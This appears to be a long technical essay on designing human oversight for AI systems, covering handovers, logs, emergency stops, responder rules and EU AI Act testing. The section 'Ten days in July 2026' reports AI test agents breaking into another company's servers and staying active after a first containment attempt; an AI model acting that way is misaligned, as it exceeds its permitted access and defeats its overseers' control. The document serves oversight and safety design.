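The information existed on paper, but the pump and the valve had separate work permits with no cross-reference. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office instead of the control room, and the handover between shifts did not mention the valve. Someone at the pump controls therefore had nothing in front of them to show that starting the pump was dangerous.

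A software team can reproduce this arrangement with two tickets in different queues. At the shop, one engineer turns off the return check to repair the warehouse feed, and another pauses the agents to update their model. Both go home at 6 p.m. The night engineer finishes the update, sees that the update ticket is complete, and asks the manager to restart the agents. The return check is still off, so the agents start paying refunds without it.

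An inferred requirement would attach the information to the component and to the restart command:

At each change of shift, the software lists every unfinished change, every safeguard that is off and every temporary setting. The incoming maintainer and overseer review and confirm the list with the outgoing staff. When someone tries to restart the agents, the software shows all unfinished work that affects them, whichever ticket it belongs to. It blocks the restart until either the maintainer has closed that work and a test with a dummy claim has shown that each safeguard is on, or the refund manager has accepted a written limit on what the agents may do meanwhile. The software never blocks commands to pause payments or roll back.

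The handover conversation matters as well as the list, because the outgoing engineer may have suspicions he has not written down. The software can make the handover harder to skip, but a tester should check whether the handover works by leaving a safeguard off at the end of one shift and asking the next shift what is wrong.

### Logs for finding faults

When the cause of a fault is unclear, the maintainer has to reconstruct what happened from the log. Six kinds of record answer most of his questions:

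| Record | Question it answers | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which model made the decision? | The exact model identifier, not just "latest" |
| Configuration | Which prompt, permissions and thresholds applied? | Prompt 31, limit $100, return check off |
| Inputs | What did the agent have to work with? | The message, the photo, and warehouse data 40 minutes old |
| Actions | What did it try, and what happened? | Payment requested, and the provider's confirmation |
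| Interventions | What did people change, and why? | The overseer held the claim because of a suspected duplicate |
| Synchronised time | What came first? | One time standard for the agents, the warehouse and the provider |

The log also needs the agent's decision, since replaying the claim may produce a different one.

When evidence comes from several systems, differences between their clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose a bad update takes effect at 09:58:00 and the first wrong payment leaves at 09:59:00. If the payment provider's clock is 90 seconds slow, its log puts the payment at 09:57:30, half a minute before the update. The maintainer would reasonably conclude that the update did not cause the error. Regularly checking each clock and logging the measured difference would prevent this mistake.

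ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft standard 24970 on AI system logging, covers many of the same topics. A log entry can include a time, a source, a type of event, the data themselves and a level of severity. The draft lists a user's override as one type of event and also allows people to add entries by hand. The logging functions must let someone trace the connections between events where managing the risk requires it and where it is feasible. Timestamps must be as accurate as the type of event requires, and the provider must justify their accuracy in the system's documentation.

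The draft also covers failures of the log itself, for example by requiring the documentation to specify how the system reacts when the log's memory is full. For the shop, the safest reaction would be to hold new refunds, since a payment without a record is hard to investigate. Logging can also slow the system, and the customers' messages it records contain personal data that not every engineer should read. The maintainer can often work with a claim number and the decision, and open the message only when he needs it.

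Developers cannot fully know what is worth recording until a system is in use, according to CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). After each investigation, maintainers should therefore note any questions they could not answer from the log and start logging the missing information. The draft has sections on continually reassessing which events to log, on events that may indicate a substantial modification of the system, and on events that help the organisation using the system to monitor it.

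The two documents are meant to work together. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one, prEN 18229-1, fits it to the EU's AI Act. Neither was final when he wrote on 5 June 2026. That month, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* was listed as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left, so a published edition may well be available by now. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027 (*prEN 18229-1*, 2026). A company that writes either draft into a contract should name the exact version, because the requirements may change before publication.

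## Emergency stops and the people who respond to emergencies

Logs help a maintainer find the cause after a fault, but people also need a way to stop the system immediately while harm is still happening. Some of those people work outside the organisation that runs it.

### How machines stop

Two international standards cover emergency stops on factory machines. One of them, IEC 60204-1, covers electrical equipment and sorts stops into three categories. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* both describe these categories, though the latter takes them from the American standard NFPA 79. The last two columns of this table are analogies, because engineers wrote the categories for machinery.

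| Category | Machine | Driverless car | Refund agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once and stops without control | The computer and motor go off while the car is moving | Someone ends the agents' programs in the middle of a payment |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Pulls over and brakes, then cannot drive off | Agents finish or cancel the current step, then lose access to the account |
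| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Waits at the kerb, ready to drive | Agents pause but keep their access |

According to *Stop Categories*, an engineering article, the standards rule out Category 2 for emergency stops because it leaves the machine powered, and a powered machine can still hurt someone. The overseer's pause at the online shop resembles Category 2, since the agents keep their access to the payment account. The pause is enough for an ordinary fault, but if the agents might act again despite it, the shop needs a control that takes away their access.

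The other standard is ISO 13850, or ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which sets out principles for the emergency stop itself. A summary from a standards seller, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, includes these:

- A single human action starts the stop.
- The stop works at all times and overrides other functions, without weakening other protections.
- It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.
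- Each button has a clear span of control, such as one section, a whole machine or a group of machines, which people can identify at the button.

The rule about resetting needs special care in software, because many servers automatically restart a program that has stopped. If the shop's button only ended the agents' programs, the server might restart them within seconds.

Motor Control Warehouse calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure", a backup to other safeguards. A shop's AI system therefore still needs refund limits even if it has a good stop button. ISO also doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, so a designer first has to work out what state the system will be in after it stops.

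### Safe states for a car and for software

Cutting the power can create a new hazard. *Stop Categories* mentions vertical machine parts that may fall when they lose power unless a brake holds them. A moving car has a similar problem. Suppose it is travelling at 35 mph, or about 15.6 metres a second. Under control, it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Without power, in this simplified example, it rolls and slows by only 0.5:

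*controlled stop: 15.6² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 24 metres*

*rolling without power: 15.6² ÷ (2 × 0.5) ≈ 240 metres*

For the longer distance, which takes about half a minute, nothing is steering the car.

Even a controlled stop may leave the car in a bad place. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This definition mentions only crashes, so a car stopped across the exit of a fire station might satisfy it. The department's rules for commercial service, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, go further by requiring a company to explain how its car will stop safely after a failure, including how it will move away from active traffic lanes where practicable.

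Software can stop instantly, but its actions may continue elsewhere. Switching off the shop's computers doesn't stop payments that the refund agents have already sent to the provider's queue, or any copy of an agent running on another server. It also doesn't disable any access keys that an agent has stored outside those computers.

A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing further harm. For these two systems, it could mean the following.

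| | Driverless car | Refund agents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Stationary, out of traffic lanes, off rail tracks and clear of emergency crews | No agent is running, and none restarts automatically |
| Ability to act | Cannot drive until an authorised person releases it | The payment provider and other services refuse the agents' keys |
| Effects elsewhere | Passengers can get out and traffic can pass | Staff have cancelled or held each pending payment, or listed it as sent |
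| While waiting | Hazard lights are on and someone answers the emergency line | People handle urgent refunds by hand |

A stop like Category 1 with a time limit makes sense for the shop. The agents get ten seconds to finish or cancel what they are doing, so they don't leave claims half-completed. If they are issuing $600 of wrong refunds a minute, those ten seconds cost at most $100. A separate program then has to remove their access, because faulty agents may ignore an instruction to finish.

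### A stop that works when the normal screen fails

The NRC expects the main control room to have manual, system-level controls for critical safety functions, so that operators can start a whole function without operating each pump and valve separately. It also expects displays of the readings that support those functions. The controls and displays must be independent of the plant's normal instruments and controls, and different from them.

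Independence and difference protect against separate problems. A second computer with its own power supply and internet connection is independent of the overseer's workstation, but if it runs the same program, it isn't different, and one bug may freeze both machines. A telephone call to the payment provider is both independent and different.

Sharing one component can remove most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose that the normal pause fails once in 100 attempts and the backup once in 50. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is

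*0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000*

If half of the pause failures come from a login service that the backup also uses, both will fail together about once in 200 attempts.

The NRC's rule covers displays as well as controls, so confirmation that the stop has worked should also come by a separate route. At the shop, the payment provider confirms the stop, as it does an ordinary pause. If the provider does not answer, the screen should show the number to call.

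Motor Control Warehouse says that an emergency stop should be available wherever someone might need it. A red button in the shop's office would not help an overseer who works at home, but she could have the same stop command on her phone. The engineer and refund manager should have it too.

It is harder to decide who may use the stop command. Requiring a login conflicts with the single-action principle, and people forget passwords under stress. But if anyone can stop a system, some people will do it for their own purposes. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The shop could put the command on devices that its staff have already signed in to, so everyone on duty could stop the agents. Only the refund manager could restart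 them.

Asking "Are you sure?" would reduce accidental stops but add a second action. A cover over a physical button, or a required one-second press, gives some protection without a second decision. How much protection a stop needs depends on what an accidental one would do. An accidental stop that delays customers' refunds by an hour does little harm, but one that makes a car brake on a motorway may cause a crash. A remote worker should therefore see which car she has selected and what is behind it before she stops it.

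People also need to know when to use the stop. The NRC's guide calls for emergency procedures based on symptoms, with clearly specified conditions for starting them, so operators can act before they know the cause. This could save the overseer time. In the design from the earlier sections, she pauses payments nine minutes after the first wrong refund, and four of those minutes go on diagnosis. Suppose that the procedure tells her to stop the agents whenever refunds without a return exceed $300 a minute:

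*alarm 3 + notice 1 + stop 1 = 5 minutes*

*loss: 5 × $600 = $3,000, instead of $5,400*

The time margin grows from one minute to five. The price is an occasional needless stop during a product recall, which only delays those refunds. The requirement could read:

> In every operating state, each person on duty can stop the refund agents with a one-second press on a device that is already signed in, or by calling the payment provider's emergency line. The stop overrides every other command. The agents have 10 seconds to finish or cancel their current step. A separate program then revokes their access and ends their processes. Within 60 seconds of the press, the device shows either the provider's confirmation that no payments are leaving the account or "NOT CONFIRMED: CALL PROVIDER". Resetting the stop does not restart the agents.

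### Four places in a nuclear emergency

During a serious reactor accident, more people need information than can usefully be in the control room. The NRC's guide assigns them to different places.

| Place | Main job | What the interface provides |
|---|---|---|
| Main control room | Run the plant and bring it under control | Alarms, readings and controls |
| Technical support centre, on the site | Analyse the accident and guide the operators | A copy of the operators' safety display, with trends from before and during the accident |
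| Emergency operations facility | Assess the danger outside the plant and recommend protective measures | Radiation, weather and plant data, in sections for different groups |
| Remote shutdown facility | Shut down the reactor from outside the control room | Displays and controls consistent with those in the control room |

The guide says the technical support centre should help operators manage the accident "without interfering" with their work, so the advisers have their own screens. If the safety display in the control room takes up several screens, the centre should have several as well, so that both groups see the same thing when they talk. Reliable voice links connect the centre with the control room, the emergency operations facility, the NRC, and state and local authorities.

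The support centre also handles environmental monitoring for the emergency operations facility until that facility is running. An AI company could copy this by naming someone to deal with outside authorities until its specialists arrive.

The remote shutdown facility's interface should be consistent with the main one, which seems to contradict the rule about different controls. Designers can satisfy both requirements by running the backup on different hardware and software while keeping the same names, units and order of steps, so that someone who has just left a smoky control room doesn't have to learn a new layout.

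The emergency operations facility also displays its own radiation level, with an alarm, so that staff know whether they can safely stay. The equivalent for an AI incident would be a warning that faulty agents can reach the emergency team's own chat or files.

### What leaders, advisers and authorities need

A small shop will not build four control rooms, but its emergency team divides work in a similar way. The incident leader decides, the technical advisers explain, and the outside authorities protect people the shop cannot. The next table is inferred from the nuclear arrangement.

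| Role | Typical decision | What they need to see | What they need to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident leader | Whether to stop everything, and whom to warn | Which stops have worked, the harm so far and its rate, and who is doing what | Order an emergency stop and reach every other role |
| Technical adviser | Which remedy to try next | The overseer's display, its history from before the fault, and recent changes | Search the records and test a remedy on a copy |
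| Outside authority | How to protect customers or the public | What is still running, who may be affected and how certain this is | Block payments or issue an instruction, and learn whether it took effect |

The leader needs less detail than the advisers. If she spends her time reading agents' records, nobody is checking whether the payment provider has received the warning. Her screen should show unanswered calls and unconfirmed stops at the top.

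Advisers can easily overload the person they want to help. If six advisers each ask the overseer one question every ten minutes, and each answer takes a minute, she has four minutes in every ten left to stop the fault. They could probably answer most of those questions themselves by looking at a read-only copy of her display.

They should be able to scroll, filter and open records on this copy without changing anything on her screen, but they should not be able to silence her alarms. Large searches should run on a separate copy of the data, because they may otherwise slow down her display when she needs it most. Like the overseer's totals, the copy should show the time of its latest data.

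One adviser can collect the others' questions and suggestions and speak to the overseer. Written advice could appear in a silent panel on her screen, with the time and the sender's name, for her to read when she has a moment. A recommendation to stop at once should come by voice. The organization would have to test this arrangement in a drill, because what suits a reactor crew may be too slow for software agents.

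### Responders who have never seen the car

Several robotaxi companies may operate in one city, each with its own models. A firefighter may see one of the cars up close for the first time when it is blocking a hydrant.

The State Assembly's paper for a June 2026 hearing describes problems with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, Cruise vehicles blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one was in a collision with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permits, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

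On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The vehicle stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The paper says the DMV acted against Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver.

This account seems to imply two interface requirements, though the paper does not state them. After a collision with a person, the car should stay where it is until someone who can see around and underneath it releases it. This applies ISO's principle that an emergency stop holds until someone deliberately resets it. The requirement needs an exception for a car on rail tracks or beside a fire, and a person should decide whether to move it.

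Investigators also need to get the whole recording directly. California's deployment rules require a recorder that keeps sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The company has to preserve the data for three years in a form readable with a commercially available tool. Taken literally, the 30-second minimum covers only the time before impact, but the dragging happened afterwards. A better specification would require recording to continue until someone has secured the vehicle.

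California's legislature passed a law on emergency communication in 2024, after public safety officials in San Francisco raised concerns. The DMV adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. These are the main duties for driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds, with the questions that each leaves open:

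| Duty | Requirement | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Staff who know the vehicle's situation answer within 30 seconds, whenever it is on a public road | How long it takes to solve the problem |
| Two-way voice device | A responder near the vehicle reaches such staff within 30 seconds | Whether people can hear each other beside a siren |
| Remote action | Staff can immobilise the vehicle, let a responder move it, or make it move as directed | How quickly they must do it |
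| Emergency geofencing message | The company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes | When the last vehicle must be gone |
| Override system, if the vehicle has one | Police and firefighters can immobilise or move the vehicle, and the company offers training | Whether a crew from another city has had the training |

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call, more than 100 times the new 30-second limit. The mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive himself.

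A geofencing message names an area that driverless vehicles must leave or avoid, for example around a burning building. The company's duty is to direct its vehicles to do so. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says it changed the definition to match the statute after some commenters objected that the draft went further. A fire chief, however, wants to know whether the road is clear. After she sends a message, an improved interface would show her the number of vehicles still in the area, updated every minute until it reaches zero, and the location of any vehicle that can't leave.

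Each company also has to publish a plan for first responders and review it at least once a year. The plan has to explain how to approach the vehicle, tell which mode it is in, immobilise it if it has an override system, disconnect its power, get passengers out and tow it away. It also has to explain how to check that the autonomous mode is off, which firefighters need to confirm before reaching into the vehicle.

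Emergency responders can train with a document on a website, but it is awkward to use at a fire, so the vehicle itself should display the most urgent facts in large type: the company, the vehicle's number, the emergency telephone number and how to immobilise it. The rules require a light or other visual indicator inside the cabin to show when the automated system is engaged. Testers should check whether someone outside can see it at night, through rain and tinted glass.

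Federal law could override the rules on the voice device and the cabin indicator, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, because they may intrude on matters that the federal vehicle safety agency regulates.

### Ten days in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is the source for the contacts between the companies on 16 and 20 July.

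| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI contacts the company to ask about its effects |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity, and OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face has already done so, and OpenAI realises that both companies are dealing with the same incident |
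| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI sent its alert eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, and the public disclosure came two days later. Hugging Face contained its side sooner, ending the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. The agents remained active on OpenAI's own network until 19 July. An incident record should therefore give separate times for containment at the victim and at the source.

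An earlier attempt at containment had not lasted. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, and had rebuilt the service by 8 July. According to its timeline, agents were back on the internet that same day. One team had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the board.

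OpenAI's investigation focuses on the models' training and behaviour and the safeguards around them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped detection and response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period ends before OpenAI told Hugging Face. None of these findings establishes that a better reporting channel would have shortened the ten days.

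The dates suggest some requirements, though all of them are inferences. The two companies were already in contact on 16 July, but they took four more days to connect the break-in with OpenAI's tests. A report of an attack should therefore include details that another company can search for in its own logs, such as exact times, network addresses and identifiers of stolen credentials, but not the credentials themselves.

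A company that finds someone else's credentials during an investigation should warn the owner immediately, without waiting to learn how the credentials got there. If an employee reported something similar weeks earlier, the incident leader's screen should show that report automatically, because it is easy to forget to search for it on the first night of an incident.

Outsiders need a way in as well. For a company that runs software agents, the requirement could read:

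> A person on duty responds within 15 minutes, at any hour, to an outside report of harm by the company's agents. That person can search the records of all running agents by time, network address and credential, and can stop any that match without first proving that they caused the harm. Within two hours, the person who made the report receives one of three answers: "match found", "no match in the systems searched" or "still searching". The reporting channel works without the company's internal network.

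The time limits are invented. A public channel will attract mistaken and malicious reports, and an attacker could use it to shut down a competitor's service. Stopping only the agents that match the report reduces this danger, much as a factory button may stop only one section of a production line. The wording "no match in the systems searched" also matters, because a plain "no" might reassure a victim when the company has checked only half of its servers.

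To test the channel, the company could run a harmless agent that leaves traces on a partner's server. Someone at the partner would have to get the agent stopped, using only those traces and the company's public website. The tester would record when the partner notices the traces, when the company answers, when the agent stops and when the partner receives confirmation.

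## What the rules require and how an interface is tested

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include some systems in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The online shop's refund agents probably fall outside this category, so the shop is free to ignore the requirements in its design. A hospital with an AI tool that checks head CT scans has less choice, so that tool is a better example of what the law requires.

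### Article 14 as a set of interface requirements

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the provider (usually the company that develops the system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both.

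The article then lists what overseers must be able to do. The second column of this table restates each ability as a requirement for the head-CT tool, and the third shows how a tool could seem to comply and still fail. Both columns are interpretations and have no official standing.

| Ability in Article 14 | Requirement for the head-CT tool | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | The reading screen names the kinds of scan on which the current version does badly | The list is in a manual that nobody opens on shift |
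| Monitor operation and detect anomalies | The safety officer sees missed bleeds and false alarms for each scanner | The chart averages all scanners and hides a fault at one of them |
| Remain aware of over-reliance | Radiologists read some scans before they see the score, and later see how often the score swayed them | They watched one training video about over-reliance |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows how many of 100 past scans with this score had a bleed | Clinicians read a low score as "no bleed" |
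| Disregard, override or reverse an output | One command replaces the score everywhere and alerts staff who saw the old one | The ward still sees the old score |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Suspending the tool sends every waiting scan to a named reader | The tool stops, and the scans wait for nobody in particular |

The article sets no time limit or acceptable error rate for any of these abilities. It requires only that the system "enable" overseers to exercise them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The wording on over-reliance is particularly weak, since a radiologist may understand the problem well and still accept a wrong score.

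When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the article forbids the deployer to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The word "separately" matters for the interface. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same wrong match in

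*0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases*

If the second reviewer sees that the first has clicked "confirmed" and simply agrees, the figure stays near 20%. The screen should therefore hide the first answer until the second reviewer has answered.

### The deployer's duties and the dates

The hospital has its own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26* as of May 2026. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirements for these people roughly match three of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues describe. The fourth, fitting intentions, has no obvious counterpart.

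If the hospital has reason to believe that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

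An overseer working at two in the morning needs a practical way to carry out these duties. The screen used to suspend the tool could also show the provider's emergency number and prepare a report with the software version, the affected scans and the time. Someone would still have to decide whether an event is serious enough to report, and the hospital should name that person in advance.

None of this is in force yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The head-CT tool is a medical device, so the later date would probably apply to it. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.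 A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for both groups.

### What the law leaves out

Maintainers appear mainly in the rules on instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these instructions must describe the necessary maintenance, including software updates, and how often to do it. They must also cover the oversight measures, any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

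A maintainer therefore gets information, but Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't specifically require a display of disabled safeguards, a clear separation between test and live systems, or a list of unfinished work at a shift change. The abilities in Article 14 are for people assigned to oversight. A maintainer benefits from them only if he is also assigned to oversight or happens to use the same screen as an overseer.

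The three articles cover emergency roles in less detail. The overseer must be able to stop the system, and the hospital must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. But the articles don't mention a way for a physician who finds a collapsed patient to learn whether anyone has read the scan. Other laws on medical devices or vehicles may fill some of these gaps. A regulator could argue that oversight can't be effective if maintainers can silently switch off a safeguard, but a designer can't count on that interpretation.

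### Guidance and draft standards

Three documents offer more detail, or soon may.

| Document | Status | What a designer can use now |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish guideline | Revised 10 December 2025, not binding | Full text with worked examples |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft of November 2025, open for comment until 16 February 2026 | The draft, if she buys it and checks for later changes |
| prEN 18229-3 | German edition of the draft published 7 August 2026, open for comment until 7 October 2026 | The draft, which may change |

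AESIA (2025), the guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid as examples. It recommends interfaces for both technical and non-technical staff, a way to switch the system off immediately, and a plan for working without it. The log should record both what the system proposed and what the responsible person finally did. The guideline also recommends that staff take special care when new data or a new model version goes into service, so it comes closer to covering the maintainer's job than Article 14 does.

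AESIA's most useful idea for testers is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For example, an insulin-dosing system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA limits this mode to test environments because someone could act on a deliberate error in a live system.

The guideline is less convincing on approvals. For high-risk systems, it generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. This may work for a doctor with a few insulin doses to check. But in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands mixed in with routine requests. A hospital that follows the recommendation should plant errors among the actions staff are asked to approve and measure how many they catch.

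AESIA also refers readers to part 1 of a planned European standard for human oversight, but that reference is out of date. CEN-CENELEC now devotes part 1 to logging and part 3, prEN 18229-3, to human oversight. According to its abstract, part 3 will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its table of contents includes "Reaction timeframe", "Testing for automation bias" and "Safe state transition". These headings don't specify how fast the reaction must be or which test to run, so a designer can't apply the standard from the table of contents alone.

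ISO/IEC 42105 is titled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems". The dates in the table come from DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, and the draft may have progressed since February. The European Commission is also preparing guidance. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidelines on compliance will supplement those on classification.

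### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places ways of checking compliance between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has received training, that someone has told her people tend to trust AI too much, and that there is a stop button. At the other, researchers watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

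The checklist is cheap and familiar, but a company can satisfy every item while its overseers miss most errors. The list can also keep growing, because someone can always add another item about skills, working hours or screen design. Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need specialists, time and often several studies. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance whether to do so after each update or change of staff.

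Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so testers may disagree about which outputs an overseer should have corrected. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company can always justify its choices afterwards.

They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. Their position paper reports no trial of this. The suggestion also misses the most worrying case, in which the checklist gives a clear pass but the oversight doesn't work. Choosing experiments by how much harm a failure could do would be safer. The hospital could use a checklist for the wording of its manual, and test real clinicians on missed bleeds whatever the checklist result.

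### The nuclear regulator's tests in order

The NRC combines both approaches in NUREG-0711, its review guide for reactor designs. Two checks on paper or on screen come first, followed by tests with real crews.

Before any of these, the company chooses a sample of situations. The sample has to include normal operation, accidents, failures of instruments and displays, and conditions in which people perform badly, such as fatigue or a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period. The company should not favour scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to go well.

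One of the NRC's hard cases is a burst tube in a steam generator when the radiation monitors have failed. The main sign of the rupture is missing, and the slight changes in pressure and water level could have other causes, so operators have to reason from their knowledge of the plant. An equivalent for the refund agents would be a surge in fraudulent claims while the warehouse feed is down.

The first check, task support verification, compares the interface with the task analysis. It finds three kinds of fault:

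- A display or control that a task needs is missing.
- It exists but doesn't suit the task, for example because it shows refunds per day when the overseer needs dollars per minute.
- It exists but no task needs it, so it only adds clutter.

The designers should investigate the third kind before deleting anything, because a display that seems useless may support a task the analysis overlooked.

In the second check, design verification, reviewers compare the interface with guidelines on matters such as labels, colours and layout. An item passes only if every instance of it complies. If one chart has a misleading scale, they should look for the same mistake on the others.

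The third step is integrated system validation, in which people use the complete interface in realistic scenarios. The shop's pause command could pass both earlier checks and still fail this one if an overseer busy with complaints doesn't notice the alarm.

The NRC has detailed advice on keeping this last test fair. The testers should have had no part in the design. The participants should be the kind of people who will do the job, but not designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations or crews with a reputation for good work. They train as they would for the real job until their performance is stable, but they don't practise the test scenarios. Crews get a similar mix of scenarios, in varied order. Testers who play outsiders on the telephone follow a script, because a hint could spoil the result.

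The company also has to write down the scenarios, measures and pass criteria before the tests begin. This partly answers the objection about after-the-fact justifications. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company has to resolve the fault before it can accept the design, and normally repeats the kind of test that found it. Several minor faults may also need correcting because of their combined effect on one task.

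### A test set for the refund agents

The shop can build its scenarios from the earlier table of tasks. One scenario can cover several cells, so seven scenarios are enough to include every operating state and involve each role at least twice. The figures are invented.

| State | What happens | Who takes part | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The agents restart with last month's model and this month's prompt | Maintainer, overseer | Nobody opens the service until the two match |
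| Normal | Operators and the overseer receive copies of old refunds, some with planted errors | Operators, overseer | They catch the required share without rejecting too many correct refunds |
| Abnormal | Refunds without a return rise to $200 a minute, because of a bad update in half the runs and a product recall in the rest | Overseer, operators | She stops the faulty payments within 9 minutes and lets the recall refunds continue |
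| Emergency, overseer absent | A fault costs $600 a minute while she is out of reach | Operators, maintainer | Someone stops the agents before the loss reaches $6,000 |
| Emergency, failed display | Her workstation freezes as she sends the pause command | Overseer, manager at the payment provider | The provider confirms that payments have stopped within 10 minutes of the first wrong refund |
| Maintenance | The return check is off for repair when the shift changes | Outgoing and incoming maintainers, overseer | The incoming staff name the missing safeguard before they restart anything |
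| Recovery | The old version is back, but 80 wrong decisions remain | Operators, overseer, maintainer, manager at the payment provider | They find all 80 and pay nobody twice |

All of these tests run on a copy of the system that cannot move real money. The overseer should work with the usual complaints, messages and small laptop screen. In most runs, a tester with a script can play the manager at the payment provider. At least one run needs the real manager, so the shop learns whether he answers the phone and knows how to block payments.

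The test with the absent overseer would probably fail. The shop's requirements allow everyone on duty to stop the agents, but they send the alarm only to her. Suppose the designers add a rule that an alarm goes to the engineer if she hasn't acknowledged it within two minutes, and that he needs one minute to notice it and one to stop the agents:

*alarm 3 + no answer 2 + notice 1 + stop 1 = 7 minutes*

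*7 × $600 = $4,200*

The loss stays below $6,000, with a margin of three minutes. The testers should run the scenario again with the new rule, this time while the engineer is at lunch.

### What to measure

The NRC distinguishes pass/fail measures, which decide whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help to explain the result. This division would suit the shop:

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Use |
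|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted faults that lead to the right action | Pass/fail |
| False alarms | Share of harmless events in which someone intervenes | Pass/fail |
| Time margin | Time available minus the time from the first wrong refund to the confirmed stop | Pass/fail, on the slowest run |
| Situation awareness | Questions about what is wrong, what it has cost and what will happen next | Diagnostic |
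| Workload | A rating after the run, and the number of complaints left unanswered | Diagnostic |
| Recovery | Wrong decisions found and corrected, and the hours this took | Pass/fail |

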